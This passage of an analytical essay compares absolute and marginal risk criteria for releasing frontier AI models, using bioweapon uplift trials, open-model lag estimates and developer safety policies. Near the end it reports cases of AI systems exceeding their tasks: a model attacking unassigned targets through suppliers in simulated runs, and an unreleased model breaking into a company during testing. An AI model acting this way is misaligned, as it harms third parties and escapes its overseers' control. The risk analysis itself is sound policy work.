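Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A regulator with a ratio limit of 2 would accept the models at the lower end of the interval, where access to LLMs reduces success by about a quarter, and at the central estimate, but would reject them at the upper end. The trial therefore did not establish whether the models met that limit, even though it was the largest of its kind at the time.

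If the yearly risk rose in proportion to success at a task, a ratio of 2.62 would fail the ratio limit but add only about 1.6 in 100 million to the baseline in Case 2. A ratio of 1.42 would pass, even though with a baseline of 1 in 100 it would add 42 in 10,000, which is 42 times the limit on D.

The trial was too small because Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes a much larger sample. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the study's power), a standard formula for the number of people in each group gives

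n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² / 0.05² ≈ 435.

Here 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.842 to the power, and 0.075 is the average of the two success rates. The trial would have needed about 870 people in total, almost six times as many as it had. The ratio is harder to measure when success without AI is rarer. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, also a doubling, would take about 2,300 people in each group.

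Other results suggest that the models gave some help. Participants with LLMs did better at four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, because models have improved and people may learn to use them better. An attacker might also have more than eight weeks, but would have to find the equipped laboratory and materials that the trial provided. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. It was consulted on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

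A second study found a much higher ratio for work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With LLMs of about the same generation, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The whole interval is above the illustrative ratio limit. Novices with LLMs also did better than experts without LLMs on three of the four tests that had results from such experts.

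Zhang and colleagues studied fewer people (57), who knew whether they had access to LLMs, which may have affected their effort. But the difference between the two studies is probably not just chance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares them, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A regulator that relies on a ratio therefore has to specify the task and the user, since nearly the same models could pass in one study and fail in the other.

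Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a group of five, one additional success changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, so a ratio from such a small trial is weak evidence of whether a model meets a limit of 2.

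### From uplift to added risk

To turn an uplift ratio into added risk, an analyst needs an estimate of the baseline. SaferAI's method builds one from separate parts. For rare attacks, the calculation is approximately

yearly probability = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds.

The analyst estimates each part twice, once without AI and once with a given model. The difference between the two results is the added risk. To estimate the damage, the analyst multiplies the added risk by the harm from a successful attack.

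Invented figures for Case 2 show how this works. Without AI, ten people each make one attempt every ten years, so there is one attempt a year, with a 1 in 100 million chance of success. With the model, twenty people each make one attempt every five years, so there are four attempts a year, and each attempt has a 25 in 100 million chance. The yearly probability of a success rises from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million. An uplift study could at best detect the 25-fold increase in each attempt's chance of success, since the other factor of four comes from more attempts.

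The chance of success can itself be the product of the chances at several steps. If an attack has five independent steps and the model makes success 1.9 times as likely at each, the whole attack is about 25 times as likely to succeed. Each step would pass a ratio limit of 2, but the whole attack would far exceed it. An analyst can't simply multiply ratios from a trial, however, because the same people tend to succeed or fail at several steps. Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32 for their whole core sequence, slightly below the 1.42 for a typical single task.

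SaferAI can't run a trial for every part of the calculation, so it asks experts. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, an expert might see a programming task and estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware with a model that can do that task but nothing harder. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. They give ranges as well as best guesses, and a computer simulation combines these into a range for the total risk. SaferAI also uses language models as simulated experts, because human experts can need up to a month of part-time work to complete a single risk model.

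Experts can be wrong about uplift. Before the results of the Hong trial came out, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of people without LLMs and 27% of those with them would complete the core sequence. They therefore expected LLMs to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, an increase of 15 percentage points, but the group with LLMs did slightly worse. An analyst who used this forecast in a risk model would probably have overestimated the risk.

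The method can also underestimate risk, and SaferAI acknowledges that it probably does so for risks with a small chance of extreme damage. Its researchers tend to select scenarios that have been common in the past, which they defend as reasonable for the next twelve months. That may work for cybercrime, where they have tested the method most, but it could miss a catastrophe with a tiny baseline.

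In one small check of its baselines, SaferAI asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which it had deliberately falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging for attacks that experts see regularly, but an expert would have much less experience for judging the baseline of a catastrophe that has never happened, and might not notice if it was a thousand times too low.

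### Conditions for accepting or refusing the release

The model in Case 2 is acceptable if its benefits outweigh an added annual risk of catastrophe of about 1 in a million. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, that risk amounts to about one expected death a year, so a model that saved ten lives a year would be worth releasing. This assumes that the baseline estimate is unlikely to be too low by a factor of a hundred or more, and that the number of attackers would not grow enough to change the result. Hosted access makes uncertainty easier to accept, because the developer can withdraw the model if the estimate proves wrong.

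Refusal is right if the catastrophe could kill billions of people and the benefits don't justify thousands of expected deaths a year. It can also be right for a smaller catastrophe if the baseline is little more than a guess, or if many people want to cause the harm and only its difficulty stops them. The case for refusal is then stronger for an open-weight release. In each case, the reason to refuse is the expected harm, so a release that multiplies the risk by only 1.5 could be just as unacceptable if the baseline were higher.

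In the variant that starts at 1 in 100,000, the model adds about 490 expected deaths a year if the catastrophe would kill a million people. Refusal is right unless the model saves more lives than that or has other benefits of similar value. An absolute ceiling of 1 in 1,000 would have allowed the release without anyone having to weigh the added deaths against the benefits.

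## The first release of a new capability

In Case 3, a developer wants to release a model with a dangerous capability that no earlier model has had. The release would raise the yearly probability of the catastrophe this capability makes possible from zero to 5 in 10,000. Under the illustrative limits, the model passes the absolute criterion, which allows a total risk of up to 1 in 1,000, but fails the marginal criterion, which allows an added risk of up to 1 in 10,000.

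### One risk and two limits

Because the baseline is zero, the model's stand-alone risk (S) equals its added risk (D), and the verdicts differ only because the limit on D is ten times stricter. Any model with a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 would pass the absolute criterion and fail the marginal one. A regulator that used the same limit for both would not face this conflict.

Setting the stricter limit amounts to forecasting how many such releases will come. If only two capabilities as dangerous as this one ever appear, the limit blocks both, even though their combined risk would not exceed the ceiling. If thirty appear that each just meet the limit, their combined risk will reach three times the ceiling.

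An analyst could calculate the risk ratio by assuming a tiny baseline risk instead of zero, but the ratio would then depend almost entirely on that assumption. It is 500,000 if the baseline is 1 in a billion and 500 million if it is 1 in a trillion, while the added risk is about 1 in 2,000 in both cases.

### The order of release

Suppose the first developer releases its model even though it fails the marginal criterion, perhaps because its country has no such rule. A second developer has an identical model. Its stand-alone risk is also 5 in 10,000, but it now adds no risk, so it passes the marginal criterion. If the second developer had released first, the verdicts would be reversed. If both released on the same day, each could claim that its model adds no risk given the other's, although together they raise the risk from zero to 5 in 10,000.

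A developer that follows the marginal criterion therefore has to wait for one that doesn't to release a new capability, and may then release a model with the same capability. The criterion keeps the capability from attackers only until the least careful developer releases it. That delay may still be valuable, but its length depends on a company or country that the criterion doesn't bind.

A single developer could also spread the capability over five successive versions that each add 1 in 10,000 to the risk. Every version would pass the marginal test unless the regulator measured the increase from a fixed past year.

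Averaging the risk a model adds over every possible order of release makes the order irrelevant. Economists call this average the model's Shapley value. With two identical models, it is 2.5 in 10,000 each, so both fail. With five, it is 1 in 10,000 each, so all five pass even though the total risk still rises to 5 in 10,000. The verdict then depends on how many rivals have built the same model, which is little better than depending on release order.

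A ceiling on stand-alone risk gives identical models the same verdict, whatever order they are released in. Both models pass in Case 3, and both would fail if S were 20 in 10,000, so the second developer could not benefit from the first one breaching the ceiling.

### Bringing a risk forward

A developer with a new capability will often argue that a rival is about to release the same thing. If that is certain, its own release only brings the danger forward. The probability it adds is

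added probability = yearly rate × lead in years,

where the lead is how much earlier the capability becomes available. At 5 in 10,000 a year, a lead of six months adds 2.5 in 10,000 and a lead of one month adds about 0.4 in 10,000. To stay within the limit of 1 in 10,000, the lead can be at most a fifth of a year, or 2.4 months.

This calculation assumes that the danger is the same every month. If defences are improving, it underestimates the added risk, because an early release gives attackers extra months when defences are weakest.

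If a company published the weights of the world's most capable model today, attackers would get its abilities earlier by roughly the time that open-weight models trail hosted ones. Epoch AI measures this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026, it found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

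The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open and hosted models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), using 70 short tasks and simulated networks that a model must take over step by step. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched the best hosted models released four months before it. On the main simulated network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. A long run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for hosted models that performed similarly.

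Epoch AI estimated the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open model. The table applies these lags to the hypothetical risk in Case 3.

| Measurement | Lag of open models | Probability added in Case 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, October 2025 | about 3 months | 1.3 in 10,000 |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | about 4 months | 1.7 in 10,000 |
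| AISI, cyber, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 1.7 to 2.9 in 10,000 |
| Epoch AI, cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 2.5 to 2.9 in 10,000 |

None of these lags is under 2.4 months, so the model would fail the marginal criterion despite the argument about rivals. That result depends on the invented limit as much as on the measurements. If the limit were 3 in 10,000, every release in the table would pass.

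The lags are uncertain too. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. An average lag is also a poor guide to when rivals will match a sudden jump. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the large gains in hacking ability that hosted models made in April 2026. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still placed it significantly below the newest hosted models.

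### Misjudging the lead

A rival's hosted model can arrive much sooner than an open one. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 71.4% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos Preview at 68.6%. If Mythos Preview's true lead were sixteen days, releasing a model like it would have added only about 0.2 in 10,000 to the risk, at the rate in Case 3.

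Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why that comparison can mislead. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and both models scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks. On Epoch's combined cyber index, the version Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). This suggests Mythos's lead was closer to four months, although the intervals overlap. At the rate in Case 3, a sixteen-day lead would pass the marginal criterion, but a four-month lead would fail it.

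Even an accurate forecast of a competitor's release can be a poor justification for publishing first. Suppose two developers would each be willing to wait two years, but each expects the other to publish in two months. Each estimates that publishing now adds a risk of about 0.8 in 10,000, finds that acceptable and publishes. Each can then cite the other's release as proof that its forecast was right. But the capability has arrived two years early, which adds a risk of 10 in 10,000 over that period, about twelve times what either developer estimated.

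A first release can also speed up rivals by showing them what is possible. They may be able to train their own models on the released model's answers (distillation). Suppose a hosted model adds no risk itself because its safeguards are so good, but its release causes an open rival to arrive after four months instead of twelve. The rival's risk then starts eight months earlier, which adds about 3.3 in 10,000 to the total risk, and the hosted developer might not count that increase.

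It isn't clear how well distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, transfers dangerous skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. If so, rivals that use distillation may acquire general ability sooner than the hardest hacking skills.

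### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can release too early even if all of them care only about the public good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group of people who can each take a step that affects everyone. If each judges independently whether to take the step, it happens as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the whole group, and is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

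Suppose publishing a model would be a mistake, and five developers each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten developers it is 89%. If the five developers published only when a majority judged the model safe, the chance would fall to about 6%. Real developers read the same research and use similar tests, so their errors are correlated and the number of developers matters somewhat less than in this example.

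Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this situation be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests, for example by discussing the decision first or deferring to the group. Giving every company or government a veto would create the opposite problem, because any one of them could block something good.

Both criteria are vulnerable to this curse, since the developer that most underestimates a risk is the first to conclude that its model meets the limit. But under the marginal criterion, one developer's mistake also permits others to release. If one developer wrongly publishes its model's weights, four others with identical models, who had correctly judged the risk too high, can now publish theirs because doing so adds no further risk. Under an absolute ceiling, they would still hold back. Holding back exact duplicates would no longer prevent any attacks, but it would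 matter if the four models were slightly more dangerous than the first.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI faced an early form of this decision with GPT-2, a language model that wrote more coherent text than its predecessors. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. In February 2019 it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

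The natural baseline was what people could already do with weaker text generators or by writing the text themselves. OpenAI's reasons come closest to a marginal criterion, because it worried about what the model would newly make easy, but it set no numerical limit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes the delayed release to a general precautionary principle, since OpenAI did not know what effect such a model would have.

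In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model. After that, withholding the original protected people much less. When OpenAI released the original in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight, though he thinks the concern was reasonable at the time. People later used language models for spam and propaganda, but mostly models far more capable than GPT-2. GPT-2 therefore provides little evidence about whether staged release works, because a model that weak would have done little damage even without the nine-month delay.

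### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had more evidence of danger when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's maintainers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance.

AISI tested the model independently and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI reports that a newer version later finished the same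 attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and an attack on a second simulated network, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10.

The test networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI also gave the model its initial access. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks, but it could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

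Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software and restricted its use to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and says over 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that these organisations could search their own systems for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

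Anthropic's stated reasons for withholding the model fit a marginal criterion, with its earlier models as the baseline. It describes a "striking leap" in cyber capabilities and says that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. It also judged that catastrophic risks remained low. This resembles Case 3, in which a model passes an absolute criterion and fails a marginal one. But the two verdicts were about different harms. The judgement of low risk concerned chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, while Anthropic withheld the model mainly because of the risk of cyberattacks.

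It is also unclear how much of the danger was new. Epoch AI finds that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits but perhaps a smaller one in discovering flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity. A regulator's verdict on added risk could therefore depend on whether attackers mainly lack knowledge of flaws or the ability to exploit them.

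Anthropic later made much of the model's general ability widely available while restricting access to its dangerous skills. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. Vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos for security or biology research. The marginal criterion then applies to what an attacker can get out of Fable, which depends on how well the safeguards work.

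### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's stated reasons for restricting GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 fit an absolute criterion better than a marginal one. Astra met the Critical threshold, which depends on what the model itself can do. OpenAI's framework associates Critical capability with unprecedented routes to severe harm, which implies a comparison with the past, but the threshold does not rise each time a competitor releases a similar model.

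OpenAI began rolling out Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. According to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

By then Astra was not clearly the first model of its kind. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Anthropic lists scores of 61% for a version called GPT-6 Cyber and 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, though the two companies' scores come from different tasks. But only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so it was a poor baseline for a public release. An attacker without access to Mythos would have gained a great deal from an unrestricted Astra.

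Limits on who may use the cyber functions address misuse, but they would not prevent the model from attacking unassigned targets while working for an approved user. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers, although nobody had asked it to. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

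### What staged access is worth

Staged access gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Suppose defenders need six months to repair the most exposed systems once they learn of a new capability. Suppose also that an openly available model carries a yearly risk of 5 in 10,000 until they finish and 1 in 10,000 afterwards, both invented figures. The table gives the risk over the first year if an open rival appears after four or seven months, the ends of the range AISI measured for hacking.

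| What the first developer does | Open rival after 4 months | Open rival after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights at once | 3.0 in 10,000 | 3.0 in 10,000 |
| Keeps the model secret | 2.7 in 10,000 | 2.1 in 10,000 |
| Gives only defenders access | 1.3 in 10,000 | 0.4 in 10,000 |

Secrecy mostly postpones the danger, because defenders don't start work until the rival's model appears. Giving defenders access shortens the dangerous period from six months to two if the rival's model appears after four months, and eliminates it if the model appears after seven.

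The benefit is smaller if an approved user leaks the model or if people don't install the repairs. Early evidence from Project Glasswing is encouraging but incomplete. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Some of the increase probably came from Anthropic's credits, which paid for much more searching, and the figures don't measure how many of the flaws were repaired. Smaller organisations may also take longer to benefit. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out in The Next Web that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

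For an open-weight model, staged access helps only if the first stage lasts long enough. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 would cover a twelfth of the six months in this example. Even a few months may be too short for biological defences such as new vaccines.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats waiting as less risky. Its author expects hosted models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, which gives people time to prepare, and thinks governments will act after the first small disasters. The author argues that an AI model would make bioterrorism twice as effective before it made it a thousand times as effective, so a minor attack should provoke a strong reaction. But the author acknowledges that there might be no minor attack first, because attacks are rare and AI progress is fast. That would be a serious problem in Case 3, because a government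 that acted after the first catastrophe could not recall the weights.

### Thirty days of government assessment

The US government has asked developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, according to Semafor. The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details. Semafor's Reed doubts that anyone can certify a model as safe and thinks the request is mainly useful for giving the government more time to prepare for what is coming.

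In the example with six months of repairs, a 30-day warning would reduce the risk in the year after open release from 3.0 to about 2.7 in 10,000. This assumes that the government tells the people who have to do the repairs. If it keeps its findings secret, the warning could fail to reduce the risk at all, though officials could still protect their own systems.

Assessment could help more with problems between developers. A government that sees several unreleased models can tell whether two companies are each about to publish because they expect the other to. It can also compare the companies' risk estimates and notice if one is far more optimistic than the others. But under a voluntary framework it can't stop the most optimistic company. According to The Next Web, the framework reportedly doesn't cover open models so far, even though their release is the hardest to undo.

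### When each verdict is right

If the catastrophe in Case 3 would kill a million people, the model adds about 500 expected deaths a year, provided nobody else would have released the capability. Accepting the model, as the absolute criterion would, is right if the benefits outweigh those deaths and few other capabilities of this kind are coming. As in Case 2, acceptance is easier to defend for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw.

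A short lead over a rival can bring a model within the limit on added risk without making its release any more worthwhile. If a rival would release the same model four months later, early release adds about 170 expected deaths in total instead of 500 every year. The added benefits shrink in the same proportion, because the public gets them only four months early.

The marginal criterion correctly rules out the release if the benefits don't justify the expected deaths, if many similar releases would together push the total above the ceiling, or if a delay would let defenders remove much of the danger with little burden on honest users. In the example with six months of repairs, the yearly risk falls to 1 in 10,000, so the model just passes the marginal criterion it failed at first.

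## Rules in force that mix the two criteria

Several developers have written policies on what they will do if a rival releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards. OpenAI's policy lets it lower its own safeguards within limits. Anthropic no longer promises to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies do, but it promises to explain its decisions. California law and an EU code contain definitions that imply their own baselines. None of these rules sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, so what they imply for the three cases depends largely on how one reads words like "significantly".

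### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

In April 2025 OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework. It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability, the two levels at which OpenAI requires safeguards, and does so without comparable protection. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in the same field, such as biology or cybersecurity, on four conditions:

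1. It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
2. It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The condition about overall risk is a marginal criterion, while the requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a ranking of companies. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50% (both invented figures), the ranking alone would allow OpenAI to lower its own to 51%, although 49 times as many dangerous requests would get through. Only the condition about overall risk might prevent this, and it depends on OpenAI's own estimate of how many attackers would have used the rival's model anyway.

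But the ranking does matter in Case 1, because OpenAI's clause requires better protection than the existing open model has, while a purely marginal criterion would allow an exact duplicate. If OpenAI published the weights, filtered training data might be one of the few protections that still worked. A hosted duplicate could qualify much more easily, because even a mediocre classifier is more protection than an open model has when attackers run it on their own hardware.

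The ranking can also lead OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards again. If a rival with a hosted model later improves its protection, OpenAI has to improve its own to stay ahead. This doesn't help if OpenAI has already published its model's weights.

OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its ordinary decisions. Before it deploys a model with High capability, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI tells the committee to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, along with the new model's capabilities, the threats and the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't attach any of the four conditions to this step. Read literally, the policy could let the committee accept somewhat weaker safeguards because a rival's model is already available, and OpenAI would not have to announce it.

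### OpenAI's baseline of 2021

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model's biological capabilities require strong safeguards. It compares the help the model gives novices with what they could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The gpt-oss decision raised the question of what else a novice can use, and for this threshold the baseline settles it by excluding all open models released since 2021. The model in Case 1 therefore counts as High, however many equivalent models a novice could download.

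OpenAI applies a similar test to decide which dangers to track. The harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it at the same scale or cost without frontier AI, using existing tools (for example, those of 2021). It must also be plausible, measurable and severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

For AI self-improvement, OpenAI compares a model's effect with what its researchers could do in 2024, but for cybersecurity it names no baseline year. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and a company could argue that a bottleneck no longer exists once an open model has removed it. A later model with the same hacking capabilities might then fall below the threshold, although a biology model that duplicated an existing one could not.

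The new capability in Case 3 could count as Critical because it creates an unprecedented threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release. In its 2025 text, OpenAI also commits to halting further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

Case 2 is harder to classify. High capability must significantly increase an existing danger, but the increase in Case 2 is large only as a ratio.

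### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, it found that Astra might already have reached that level in cybersecurity, and only then announced a rewrite. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter monitoring, security and alignment work during training, which OpenAI promises to bring together in the framework. The document doesn't mention the marginal-risk clause. Constantin reported that outside organisations would take part in the revision, and that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework.

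OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November, so it is unclear whether the clause will survive. The company was still working on a framework for its new training practices in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September. However, it still uses the system of thresholds. On 5 November OpenAI rated another model Critical under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

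The changes announced in August address a danger that the clause hardly covers. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Such a break-in is no less harmful when a rival trains its models carelessly, so OpenAI could hardly cite a rival's carelessness as a reason to weaken monitoring of its own training.

### Anthropic's turn to collective risk

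Anthropic's policy used to be closer to an absolute criterion. The company promised safeguards that would reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. But a footnote in version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures and Anthropic itself would add little to the risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

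In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made this exception the general approach. The policy, which reached version 3.4 in July, presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the total risk from AI depends on several developers and no single one can control it. If a careful company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic writes that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

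The argument combines two claims that need different evidence, and Anthropic could be right about either. The first is that a pause would prevent little harm because rivals would cause it anyway. This claim depends on overlap, so it is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. The second is that the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders. If so, Anthropic's added risk could be negative even if its model duplicates nothing, but an uplift study can't measure a company's good influence.

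Anthropic had another reason to move away from fixed rules. Two weeks before version 3, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. A rule that requires specific safeguards beyond a threshold works poorly if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained and lets the developer judge how to make it.

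### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

Anthropic now lists what it plans to do on its own separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table gives shortened versions of these lists for the four capabilities it covers.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, such as classifiers and access controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
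| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems won't make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
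| Automating AI research | Log all critical development work, test models' behaviour and research better security | A strong argument covering state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry recommendation for known weapons and for sabotage, though it can't guarantee that it will. It makes no such prediction for new weapons. The two columns differ most for automated research, which involves the most powerful models. There, Anthropic expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk but says that it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

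The test in the recommendations on weapons is whether people become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This wording leaves Case 2 as unresolved as OpenAI's does.

Anthropic fixes a baseline for new weapons. A model crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so later open models don't raise the threshold, and a duplicate in Case 1 would still cross it. Anthropic gives no such year for known weapons, so it's unclear whether a novice in that row has access to today's open models.

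### Risk Reports and marginal arguments

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, it assesses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. A reader could therefore learn both that Case 1's model is dangerous and that it adds little risk beyond what already exists.

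When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because of a marginal argument, its report must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

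These requirements make a marginal argument more visible and harder to get approved, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic may add, whereas OpenAI's clause forbids a meaningful increase. Anthropic could in principle acknowledge a large increase in a published report and argue that the benefits are larger still. A marginal argument also doesn't automatically lead to outside review, which Anthropic requires only when a report both covers models that automate AI research and withholds important information from the public, or when the Trust asks for it.

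Anthropic defines a marginal argument as one that treats Anthropic's own risks as relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. Read strictly, "unavoidably" would cover open models already in circulation but not a rival's hosted model, which the rival could still withdraw. Anthropic doesn't say whether it means the word that strictly.

Anthropic may not always need to compare its models with those of rivals. In the misalignment chapter of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the misalignment it knows of has low expected harm. Both claims are about its own models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the evaluation organisation METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

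### Commitments that depend on competitors

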